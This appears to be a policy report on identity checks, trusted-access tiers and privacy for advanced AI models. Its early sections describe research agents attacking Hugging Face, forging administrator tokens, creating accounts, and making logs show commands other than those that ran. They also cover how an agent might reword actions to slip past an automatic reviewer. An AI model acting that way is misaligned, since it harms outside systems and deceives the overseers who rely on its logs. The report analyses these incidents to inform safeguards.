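The two incidents show that agents don't stay within bounds just because someone knows who runs them. But neither involved a customer who feared losing access, so they don't show whether a firm with a contract, a reputation and liability for damages would supervise its agents more carefully than an anonymous one.

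The tests were also unusually likely to produce this behavior. OpenAI's main research model, which it never intended to release, had training that favored persistence and teamwork. Many of its tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI's instructions sometimes led agents to believe, wrongly, that they couldn't succeed without going beyond the task.

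In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI has an interest in this result and nobody has reported repeating it, but it is a good reason not to apply the July rates to an office assistant.

The 700 agents that joined the attack were more than half of the 1,200 on the message board, but a much smaller share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000, the attackers would be 3.5% of them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Calculating a rate from that count would also require the number of runs that went well.

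Customers in the stricter security tiers do resemble the testers. They run models with reduced refusals on offensive tasks, sometimes for hours, so what happened in July is more relevant to them than to customers who use a model to summarize contracts.

### Giving the agent an identity of its own

Several proposals would extend identification from customers to their AI agents. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggest assigning an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information such as whether the system has a safety certificate and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They compare this to aviation, where an ID picks out one aircraft and also gives access to information about others of its type. They think IDs are most justified for systems that can have large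 effects, for example by moving money or contacting people.

With such an ID, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI to stop its agents on the first day, but only if the agents had shown it, and they were using other people's logins. A website could refuse any software without an ID, but it would have to tell software from people, and an agent using a person's login looks like a person. Agent IDs would therefore work best for agents that show their ID but make mistakes, such as one that books the same hotel room 50 times.

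*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses permission as well as identity. It proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. A website would receive three digital tokens, which identify the user, identify the agent, and show what the user has authorized the agent to do. The user could limit the authorization, and the tokens would leave a record for auditors.

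This could help with vetting security testers, because approving a tester doesn't show that a target's owner has agreed to a test. For example, the owner of a payment site could issue a token that lets one firm's agents test the site on Thursday between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The agents' software could block attacks on any address the token didn't cover, and the owner could tell an authorized test from a real attack.

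Delegation tokens limit an agent only if the software that checks them works properly. In late June, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the package server to turn a forged token into a valid one with administrator rights. They also created administrator accounts, and OpenAI removed 22 of them on July 20. An agent skilled enough for advanced security work may be able to attack the identity system itself.

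Governments are at an early stage of identifying AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, wants a common system that gives agents something like a digital birth certificate. In August he said the government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across its agencies. His office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn. He also said that ordinary security practice gives each user as little access as possible, whereas people tend to give an agent everything it needs to work independently.

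Because the attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on exposed service credentials, the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends more traditional security measures: giving software the least access it needs, using credentials that expire quickly, and watching how programs use their logins. Companies can take these measures without waiting for a standard on agent IDs.

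### Limits on the actions themselves

A provider or customer can also control what an agent does, regardless of who is using it. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an auto-review mode in which another model examines any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent carries it out. The reviewing model can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI applied auto-review to a selection of the runs involved in the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

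The test was preliminary, and the agents in those runs were not trying to get past a reviewer. A persistent agent might keep rewording a dangerous action until the reviewer let it through. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, ten attempts would give the agent a 65% chance of success. Repeated blocks should alert anyone monitoring the agent long before the tenth attempt.

A reviewer also has to see the action the agent will actually take. Some of OpenAI's agents learned to make the record show a different command from the one that ran, and METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The cases it noticed were small tests, and the agents had to take visible steps to set up the mismatch. Still, review and logging need to run somewhere the agent can't alter them.

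| Measure | When it takes effect | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the customer | Mostly after someone notices harm | A customer that can control its agents | The customer doesn't know what they are doing |
| Agent ID | When the agent contacts another system | Systems that ask for an ID | The agent uses somebody else's login |
| Delegation token | When the agent asks for access | Software that checks tokens correctly | The agent exploits a flaw or forges a token |
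| Automatic review | Before a risky action | A reviewer outside the agent's control | The reviewer misjudges the action |
| Sandbox and network limits | Whenever the agent runs | Correct settings and sound software | The agent finds another way out |

Monitoring an agent's reasoning may give an earlier warning than reviewing its actions. OpenAI says, in hindsight, that the system it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The warning would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June, when they investigated an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

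Identity checks and limits on agents' actions work best together, because a provider can make the limits a condition of a vetted customer's access. OpenAI did not require this in August. It was "strongly encouraging" Daybreak customers who used Codex to switch from full access to auto-review, through the app's default settings, but they could decline. Its hardware-key rule for individual members made it stricter about who signed in than about what their agents did afterwards.

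Requiring auto-review would be fairly simple in Codex, where OpenAI writes the software that runs the agent. It would be harder to require of API customers who run agents with their own software. OpenAI could ask them to attest that they review risky actions, but it would need an audit, or a technical signal from the customer's system, to know whether they did.

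## Handling the identity data collected

OpenAI, Anthropic and LinkedIn all use Persona to check IDs. A company the customer has never heard of may therefore store their passport photo, under rules that the AI company sets.

### What the contractor may collect

Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy*, updated on April 9, 2026, covers the checks it runs for other companies. Besides the ID and selfie, Persona may collect tax forms, utility bills, a Social Security number, and a scan of facial geometry made from the two photos. It may record the device's IP address, operating system and identifiers, and look the person up in government registries, credit bureau files and social media. People also authorize their mobile carrier to share account and device information for as long as they remain customers of the company that ordered the check.

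No single check uses everything on this list. The AI company chooses the checks. The help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic mention only the ID, the selfie and business details, so an applicant who reads all three documents can't tell whether Persona will consult a credit bureau.

### Who holds the data and for how long

| Data | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| ID and selfie, Anthropic | Persona; Anthropic can view them | A limit set by Anthropic, with no figure on its help page |
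| ID and selfie, OpenAI organization verification | Persona; OpenAI's help page doesn't explain what OpenAI receives | One year, according to Persona's chief executive |
| ID or selfie, ChatGPT age check | Persona; OpenAI gets only a birthdate or an age prediction | Up to 7 days |
| Facial geometry scans | Persona | Until the check ends, or up to three years after the person's last contact with Persona |
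| ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Prompts sent through OpenAI's API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default |

Anthropic promises not to copy ID images and selfies to its own systems, so a breach of those systems wouldn't expose them. It doesn't make the same promise about an organization's registration details. Two copies of its help page from late August 2026 differ on what Persona may do with the data. One allows Persona to use it to improve fraud prevention, while the other lets Anthropic's partners use it only to provide and support verification and fraud prevention.

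OpenAI says it never receives the ID or selfie used for age checks, but it is less clear about organization verification. Its *Europe privacy policy*, updated on August 24, 2026, covers information people give a vendor to establish their identity, but the retention section sets no fixed period for keeping it. The one-year retention figure comes from Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, in emails that a security researcher published as *the watchers, pt. 2* (celeste, 2026). Song also said that no Persona customer may keep data for more than three years.

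Persona's software lets its customers retrieve ID checks automatically, but this doesn't show that OpenAI uses the feature. A user of OpenAI's forum concluded from it that OpenAI could collect the documents whenever it liked. The same user assumed that Persona keeps IDs indefinitely, which Song's three-year limit contradicts.

The retention period largely determines how much a thief can steal at once. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 people a day. If its contractor deletes each ID after seven days, the contractor holds about 7,000 IDs at any time. With a one-year limit it holds 365,000, and with a three-year limit about 1.1 million.

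Forum users have also questioned whether the checks are legal. One argued that consent to a face scan isn't freely given under European law if refusing means losing access to a model. Although he said he wasn't a lawyer, his objection is serious wherever a provider offers no other way to verify identity. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a developer quoted an Oregon law that restricts what businesses may store after swiping a driver's license. The law defines swiping as passing the card through a device that reads its magnetic strip or bar code, so it may not cover a photo of the license taken at home.

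### When stored documents leak

In 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord through 5CA, an outside contractor (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). Discord said the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams. Even if a company deletes documents promptly after verification, hackers can still steal copies that people sent when they appealed.

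In late August 2026, a criminal website called Nexus was reportedly selling a much larger collection of scans, covering over 170 million IDs from North America, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity*. They included 153 million driver's licenses, 10 million identity cards and 3 million travel documents. The site went offline in early September.

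Investigative reporters linked the scans to IDScan.net, another identity verification company, but nobody has definitively established their source. The FBI's New Orleans office is investigating. Nothing in the report connects the scans to an AI company's customers.

Stolen scans also make identity checks easier to pass. A forger with a scan of a real license has a valid name, number and layout, and needs to change only the photo. A leak at one company therefore weakens the checks at other companies, including AI providers.

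People whose data leaks may have trouble getting compensation. Under Persona's terms, US residents give up the right to join a class action, including over face scans, and few people would sue alone over one leaked license. The waiver also extends to disputes with Persona's clients if Persona could be liable, so it might cover some claims against an AI company.

### When a legal name is attached to prompts

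Identity checks can also reduce privacy without any leak. OpenAI already collects a ChatGPT user's name, payment details and prompts, but a user can give a false name. Once a government ID has confirmed the name, anyone with access to both the verified name and the prompts can be much surer who wrote them. Deleting the ID image doesn't undo this if the provider has copied the name to the account.

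Because identities are linked to prompts, an investigator can ask for a suspect's prompts or ask who wrote a suspicious prompt. OpenAI says it may give personal data to authorities when the law requires it, but also when it decides "in our sole discretion" that somebody has broken its terms or the law. It may share data with "industry peers" on the same grounds. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (May 2026 version) contains the same terms. Anthropic promises to disclose identity data to anyone other than its contractors only in response to valid legal process. The two companies' terms aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's cover only verification data and OpenAI's cover personal data in general.

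Linking customers' identities to their prompts could seriously harm some of them, though most have little to fear. A journalist who asks a model to summarize leaked documents may reveal enough in the prompts to identify the source. A dissident may have to verify with a passport issued by the government they criticize, and a pseudonym no longer protects them if that government obtains the records. Researchers who study extremist groups or dangerous pathogens write prompts that look alarming out of context. Their accounts are also more likely to be banned, and OpenAI may keep data from banned accounts longer.

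Verifying through an employer gives users some privacy from the AI company. If a newspaper verifies as an organization, the company may need only one administrator's ID, and the reporters can work under the newspaper's account. But administrators of OpenAI's business accounts can read members' content, so reporters lose some privacy from their employer.

Zero data retention protects people better because it leaves no stored prompts to link to a name. OpenAI offers it to API customers only after approval, so a freelance journalist may not get it.

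### The exposed code at Persona

On February 16, 2026, celeste and two other researchers reported that they had found 2,456 files of Persona's source code at a web address intended for government work. The report led to accusations that went well beyond what the files showed.

| Claim | What outsiders could establish | Persona's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could read the code | True, and Persona confirmed it | It was a mistake on a test site that held no customer data |
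| Persona runs 269 kinds of check | The code contains them, but doesn't show which ones a client uses | Clients choose from these options |
| A watchlist service for OpenAI had run since November 2023 | Public certificate records show the web address existed from then | It compares only name, birthdate and country with sanctions and warning lists, and stores nothing |
| Persona sends OpenAI users' data to federal agencies | The code has a feature for filing reports with financial-crime agencies | Financial institutions file their own reports; no OpenAI data is sent |
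| Persona works with US immigration enforcement | The site's name, "onyx", matched a surveillance product; the code never mentions the agency | An engineer named it after a Pokémon |

Harris (2026), Persona's security director, explains in *Post-incident review* that the code was the part that runs in visitors' browsers. Everyone who uses Persona downloads this code in compressed form, but the exposed files made it readable. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the report. The site had been created 12 days earlier, and the company had no automated scan to detect the exposure. Harris blames an unclear policy on test sites.

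The claim about federal agencies spread furthest. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* reported it as an allegation. The researchers showed that the software could file reports with federal agencies, but not that anyone had used it to report an OpenAI user. Song's denial is equally hard to check from outside because, as celeste points out, a service that stores data looks the same from the network as one that doesn't.

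Song answered six of the researchers' 18 questions fully and three in part. He didn't give an error rate for the software that labels some selfies "High Risk" and recommends rejecting them, or explain when police can get data about people who fail a screening. An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's settings at Persona could answer most of these questions and publish the answers without publishing the code.

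Collecting less data also makes it harder to tell people apart. In the emails, Song said that more than 99% of matches against lists of sanctioned people and politicians are false, because the software compares so few details. Persona offers clients an optional face comparison to clear people wrongly matched, though he said OpenAI doesn't use it for this. A provider that screens only names, birthdates and countries collects little from each person but needs another way to clear those who share a name with somebody on a list.

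### Proving a fact without handing over a document

Some newer credentials let people prove what a provider needs to know without giving it a permanent copy of their ID. The most developed is the mobile driver's license. Used online, it works roughly like this:

1. The state agency puts the holder's details on their phone and signs them cryptographically. It can also tie the license to a secret key on that phone.
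2. The provider asks for particular details, such as name and birthdate.
3. The holder approves the request with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, and the phone sends only those details.
4. The provider checks the agency's signature, whether the agency has revoked the license, and whether the phone holds the right key.

AI can imitate the look of a digital license but not the agency's signature, and a stolen scan doesn't include the key on the holder's phone. The US standards agency NIST has drafted a voluntary guide for banks that want to accept these licenses. However, the licenses don't show that the holder is honest or stop people from selling their verification. The US Treasury has warned that badly designed systems could create central stores of personal data for thieves to target.

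Sending only some of the details is called selective disclosure. In the narrowest case, the holder proves a single attribute, such as being over 18, without revealing a name or even a birthdate. This could have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two of the company's models. A driver's license wouldn't have been enough, since noncitizens can hold one, but a credential based on a passport could have confirmed citizenship and nothing else.

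Hiding a person's name doesn't always make them anonymous. If the phone presents the same signature or key each time, companies can compare records and recognize the customer. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system designed to prevent this. An issuer, such as a government, would check that somebody is a real person and give them only one credential. The person would appear under a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer could connect the pseudonyms, even by pooling their records. Each service could still recognize returning users and limit each person to one account.

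| Aim of the check | Signed license with name | Single attribute | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter misuse with legal penalties | Yes | No | No, though the service can ban the pseudonym |
| Trace misuse to a person | Yes | No | No |
| Stop one person from opening many accounts | Yes | No | Yes, if the service accepts only one issuer |
| Screen against sanctions lists | Yes | Only if an issuer certifies the result | No |
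| Restrict access by age or nationality | Yes, if the license shows it | Yes | No |

A personhood credential would suit a provider that mainly wants to stop competitors from copying its model through thousands of accounts. It would be a poor choice for a program that lets users generate working exploits, because the provider wants to know whom to report. As a compromise, an independent body could hold users' names and release them only under a court order. The provider would ordinarily see only a pseudonym, but investigators could still trace a serious attack.

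As of November 17, 2026, OpenAI still refused mobile driver's licenses and digital ID cards for identity verification. Applicants who had these safer credentials therefore had to submit an image of the physical card.

### A test for collecting too much

An auditor, or a customer deciding whether to apply, can ask five questions about each item of data:

1. Which aim does it serve? "Security" is too broad an answer, while "stopping banned users from returning" is specific enough to test.
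2. Would a yes or no be enough? A provider that only needs to know whether somebody is an adult doesn't need their address.
3. What does the provider still need after it has made its decision?
4. Who can connect the name to the prompts, and does anyone else have to approve it?
5. Does the deletion date also apply to copies held by support contractors and in appeal files?

OpenAI's rule that each person can verify only one organization illustrates the third question. To enforce it, OpenAI has to recognize an ID it has seen before, but it doesn't need to keep the picture. It could have Persona use a secret key to turn the document's country and number into a code, store the code, and delete the image after the appeal period. If someone submitted the same ID again, it would produce the same code. A thief who stole the codes but not the key couldn't use them to copy a license or imitate a face.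 The images might still help investigators compare suspected forgeries, but that is a reason to keep only the suspicious ones, rather than everyone's for a year.

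## Who loses access

Some people can't verify their identity because they have no document that the provider accepts. Others have a valid passport but are excluded because they live in an ineligible country, work for a company whose owner makes it ineligible, or are too young. The table lists the main exclusions.

| Who loses access | Rule | What they can still use |
|---|---|---|
| People without an accepted photo ID | OpenAI and Anthropic want an original, physical government document | Models that need no identity check |
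| Residents of countries a provider doesn't serve | No accounts there | Other providers' models and open-weight models |
| Residents of regions without Daybreak | OpenAI can't approve them for the program | ChatGPT |
| Companies under Chinese control | Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 | Other developers' models |
| People under 18 | OpenAI refuses them Daybreak | Their existing access |
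| Individuals applying for offensive tiers | Daybreak Red, Red Team Access and Specialized Access take applications only from organizations | Daybreak Blue or Defense Access |
| Testing firms less than a year old or with fewer than two certified testers | Anthropic wants another credential for Red Team Access | Defense Access |
| Foreign nationals, June 12 to 30, 2026 | A US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models |

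### People without the right document

The World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification* estimates that more than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, down from just over 1 billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births nobody registered, so at most about 400 million are adults. In sub-Saharan Africa, around 80% of adults have an ID, but in nine countries fewer than 70% do. In some places women are less likely than men to have one, and in Niger the gap is 20 percentage points.

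Few of these adults are likely to apply for a restricted AI model. In many developing countries they have more basic problems, and about 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card. The applicants the rule blocks probably have some document, but the wrong kind. OpenAI rejects expired cards and temporary paper licenses, so a programmer whose new license is still in the mail needs a passport or has to wait. It does accept residence permits and employment authorization cards, so someone from an unsupported country who lives in Berlin can probably verify with a German permit.

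Digital credentials protect privacy better than photographs of ID cards, but a provider that accepted only digital credentials would exclude far more people. The World Bank counts 2.9 billion people without access to a digital ID for online transactions, more than three times the number with no ID at all. Even in the surveyed countries that have such a system, only about 32% of adults said they owned a digital ID. Providers would do better to accept both digital credentials and physical documents.

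### Ownership, age and size

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic worried that the law in those regions can force a parent company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A German software firm could therefore lose access to Claude if a Chinese group bought it, even if its staff, code and customers stayed the same. A Chinese citizen working for a German-owned competitor would keep access, because the rule is based on who owns the company.

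The rule is reasonable if the danger comes from whoever can give the company orders. But it is hard to enforce, since Anthropic doesn't ask applicants on its help page to list their owners. A company that declares a Chinese parent will lose access, but it might keep access by hiding the parent behind a holding company.

OpenAI won't approve anyone for Daybreak if their identity check shows they are under 18. A contract with a minor is often hard to enforce, which weakens the threat of legal consequences. The age limit disadvantages a small group, such as 17-year-olds who already report flaws through bug bounties.

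Adults who work alone can get into the lower tiers, but some rules suit them poorly. Anthropic lets bug bounty hunters use Defense Access to confirm that a flaw is real, but it reserves exploit development for Red Team Access, which they can't apply for. At OpenAI, only Red gives users fewer refusals on Astra, though the company says it is working to extend this to Blue. OpenAI also requires individuals to turn on an account-security setting that isn't available on employer-managed accounts, so a researcher who has only a work account may have to pay for a personal one.

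A new testing firm's main obstacle is having to wait until its registration is a year old, unless it has a credential such as a recent CVE credit. AISI estimates that open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks in less than a year, so by the time the firm qualifies, anyone may be able to download a model as good as the one it first wanted. Its established rivals will have moved on to a newer model by then.

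### Refusals without reasons

In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer in California wrote that Persona told him on August 8, 2025 that his verification had succeeded. He said OpenAI then denied him access to the models he wanted without giving a reason or letting him try again.

Another thread, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, offers a possible explanation. Owners of businesses in OpenAI's highest usage tier complained there that they couldn't verify. An OpenAI staff member replied that the error was expected when an organization "trips an integrity flag", even if its ID and usage tier were valid. So even after Persona approves a person, OpenAI can refuse them because of something about the account. The staff member didn't explain what sets off a flag.

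OpenAI later traced most of the recent cases to two other causes. Some people had already used the same ID to verify a different organization, and some recently upgraded accounts had got stuck in a state where verification wouldn't start or finish. None of the three explanations involves forged documents.

One customer in the thread rejected both of the later explanations. He said he had sent OpenAI his articles of incorporation and several government IDs, and he blamed the face match because he had aged 12 years since his ID photo. OpenAI looked up his account and replied that it had been approved on August 11. Another man verified his personal account and then couldn't verify his business. Staff told him to use a different ID or wait 90 days. Since OpenAI now limits each person to one account or organization, the same mistake could be permanent unless a colleague can verify instead.

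The rules on exceptions have also tightened, at least on paper. In the 2025 thread, OpenAI staff mentioned manual exceptions in rare cases, but its November 2026 help pages rule out manual overrides for both organization verification and Daybreak.

An outsider can't calculate a rate from these individual cases without knowing how many people applied, how many the provider refused and how many of those refusals it reversed. The help pages for OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs and Microsoft's policy pages include none of these figures. The providers must have them, because every decision leaves a record.

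### Large customers and their competitors

Size has helped some customers avoid the check. According to OpenAI's staff in the 2025 thread, an organization could get the o3 model either by verifying or by belonging to a "trust group", which typically consisted of customers in the top two usage tiers with mature accounts and good billing records. High spending alone wasn't enough, as the complaints from top-tier customers show, but a new company that spent little could get access only by verifying.

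Microsoft's preference for managed customers and Anthropic's evidence list for Red Team Access both favor large organizations. A large bank can submit an annual report and an audit certificate that it needed anyway, while a three-person firm may have to pay for certifications just to apply.

Approval gives a firm a commercial advantage by changing what it can offer. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed far more simulated attacks with Red Team Access than with Defense Access. If an approved firm and an unapproved one bid for the same contract, the approved firm can promise more automated testing in the same number of days. Skilled people still do much of this work, so the firms will differ by less than the test scores do.

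Partner programs could widen the gap between partners and new competitors. OpenAI's security partners can build its restricted models into what they sell, an advantage that a new competitor can't match. The providers' announcements don't include the data on contracts and prices that would show whether the partners have gained customers as a result.

There is little evidence that refused developers switch to other models. The California customer wrote that he was being forced to move to competitors to keep his projects going, but this is only one angry customer's account of his plans. He also believed that OpenAI was the only major AI provider demanding a government ID. By April 2026, Anthropic was asking some users for one too. Developers who object to ID checks now have fewer closed models to move to, which makes open-weight models the obvious alternative.

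A provider could measure part of this from its own billing records by comparing how much refused and approved applicants of similar size spent in the six months after the decision. A sharp fall in spending among the refused applicants would suggest that they had taken their work elsewhere, though some might have abandoned it. A survey of the refused applicants could show how many did each.

### Governments and banks outside the United States

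The dispute over Mythos shows what happens when a central bank or government agency is excluded. Large US banks got the model first. On April 21, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) quoted people who expected European banks to follow. Reuters also reported that the rollout might take days or weeks and that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, had urged equal access to prevent misuse.

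Three weeks later, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that Europe's banks, software companies and governments still couldn't test their defenses against Mythos. On May 19, Payment Expert (2026) reported its understanding that the testing group included no institution based in Europe.

Supervisors still expected the banks to prepare. In the week of May 25, the European Central Bank summoned the banks it supervises to discuss the risks from Mythos and similar models, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026). DORA, an EU law, requires financial firms to manage such risks but doesn't entitle them to use the models, so the banks had to manage a threat they couldn't examine directly.

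European politicians had meanwhile become impatient. Anthropic did not attend a European Parliament hearing on Mythos on May 6, citing short notice. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, called its absence "extremely worrying", as Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reports. At the end of the month, European Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at about the same time.

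After the US order of June 12, Cisco and the security company Dragos kept the older preview version of Mythos, while ENISA was cut off, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA seems to have lost an offer and not a working account, because the Commission said on July 1 that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (*EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, MLex, 2026). By then some US federal agencies had Mythos 5 back, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

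ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by September 10, five months after Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's AISI, which had tested the original model, did not get 5.1 either. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) reports, citing a British government source, that national security officials feared this would set a pattern. Anthropic declined to comment, so its reasons are unknown.

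US policy can't be the whole explanation. Sfrijan (2026), *UE obține acces la Mythos 5, cel mai puternic model AI*, reports that a Commission spokesman told reporters ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, by September. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was under Washington's June order, but it had already kept European institutions waiting for two months before the order was imposed.

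### A rule about nationality

The June suspension belongs among these exclusions because the order was based on nationality rather than customers' conduct. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

A customer would have found such a rule very hard to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, points out that people can use a model without logging in to it. For example, a French engineer in Boston might use a coding tool that automatically picks the newest Claude model. Her request would reach Fable 5 through her employer's API key, and an agent might send it for her after she has gone home. To comply, the employer would have to know her citizenship and trace every tool that might call the model. Anthropic avoided the problem by turning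 the models off for everyone.

In an open letter on June 14, security experts protested that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Works to Strike Deal With White House on Mythos Ban* (2026). Defenders lost little ability to find the flaws described in the report that prompted the order, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same ones. That finding also undermines the case for the order.

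Outside the United States, the political effect may last longer than the suspension did. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Cohere competes with Anthropic and would gain if customers wanted a second supplier. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicted that Brussels would see the episode as support for its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to keep the EU's access to important AI from depending on foreign governments.

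### The providers' defense

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell unsuccessful applicants that they can keep using the models they already have. For most people this is enough. Someone who wants help reviewing their own code doesn't need a trusted-access program, and Anthropic says so on its page.

Continued access to older models is less useful to a company whose competitors keep getting better ones. When OpenAI put o3 behind verification in 2025, customers who failed the check kept their older models while others gained access to o3. A company that Anthropic's ownership rule excludes cannot fall back on an older Claude model, because the rule covers all of them.

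Providers can also point to the routes they have opened for individuals. An independent researcher can get the newest Mythos model through Defense Access, which would have seemed very unlikely in April 2026. But the safeguards differ by tier, and in the published tests the tiers open to individuals gave little extra help with offensive work. These routes therefore work well for defenders but poorly for independent penetration testers.

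Anthropic sets target times for most reviews but says Red Team applications are taking longer. These targets don't show how long reviews actually take, and neither company's help page gives average waiting times, so applicants have to trust that any improvement is real.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to tell people why they were refused. A provider can name the type of problem without giving details, such as an unreadable photo, an ID that has already verified another organization, an ineligible organization, or a concern about the account. OpenAI's staff gave explanations of this kind on a public forum in 2025. A person who learns that their ID is already in use can ask a colleague to verify instead, and an attacker learns almost nothing from the same explanation. Providers fear that explanations will teach attackers how to get through, and some details would, such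 as which part of a fake license the software detected.

Appeals add costs and let in some attackers. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 refused applicants appeal, and each case takes a reviewer half an hour at $60 an hour. The reviews cost $9,000. If they restore access to 100 honest users who would each have lost $4,000 of work, the benefit is $400,000. If the reviewers also admit one attacker who causes $200,000 of harm, the appeals are still worthwhile, but a second such mistake would wipe out the gain. With these invented numbers, appeals make sense for ordinary models and lower security tiers. For the most dangerous biology work, where one mistake could do far more harm, an appeal should require new evidence and a second reviewer.

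Sponsorship can help people who can't provide the standard evidence. It already exists in a limited form, since OpenAI may verify enterprise customers through their organization instead of checking each person's ID. An open-source foundation or bug bounty platform could similarly vouch for a researcher who works alone, and lose the right to sponsor others if that person misused the access. The sponsor would need staff to supervise people it doesn't employ. Few small foundations would agree if they also had to accept the unlimited liability in OpenAI's security contract, so the provider would have to cap that liability and bear more of the risk. Sponsorship also favors people with connections, so a capable researcher in Lagos whom no foundation has heard of would still lack access.

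With supervised access, the provider gives a researcher access to the capability for one job. The researcher works in an environment hosted by the provider that can reach only the agreed target, while an employee of the provider watches. If one person can watch four 20-hour sessions at once, each session takes five hours of staff time, or $300 at the same wage. This would suit a young firm with a signed client but no track record. A supervisor can't follow a fast agent action by action, so the network limits have to prevent most misuse. Some clients will also refuse to let an AI company see their weaknesses.

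Foreign evaluators could use the same arrangement to test a model before release without holding a copy of it. They would give up some independence, because a provider that can see the tests can prepare its next model for them. AISI and ENISA might accept that for an initial evaluation, but they would also need private tests before anyone else relied on their results.
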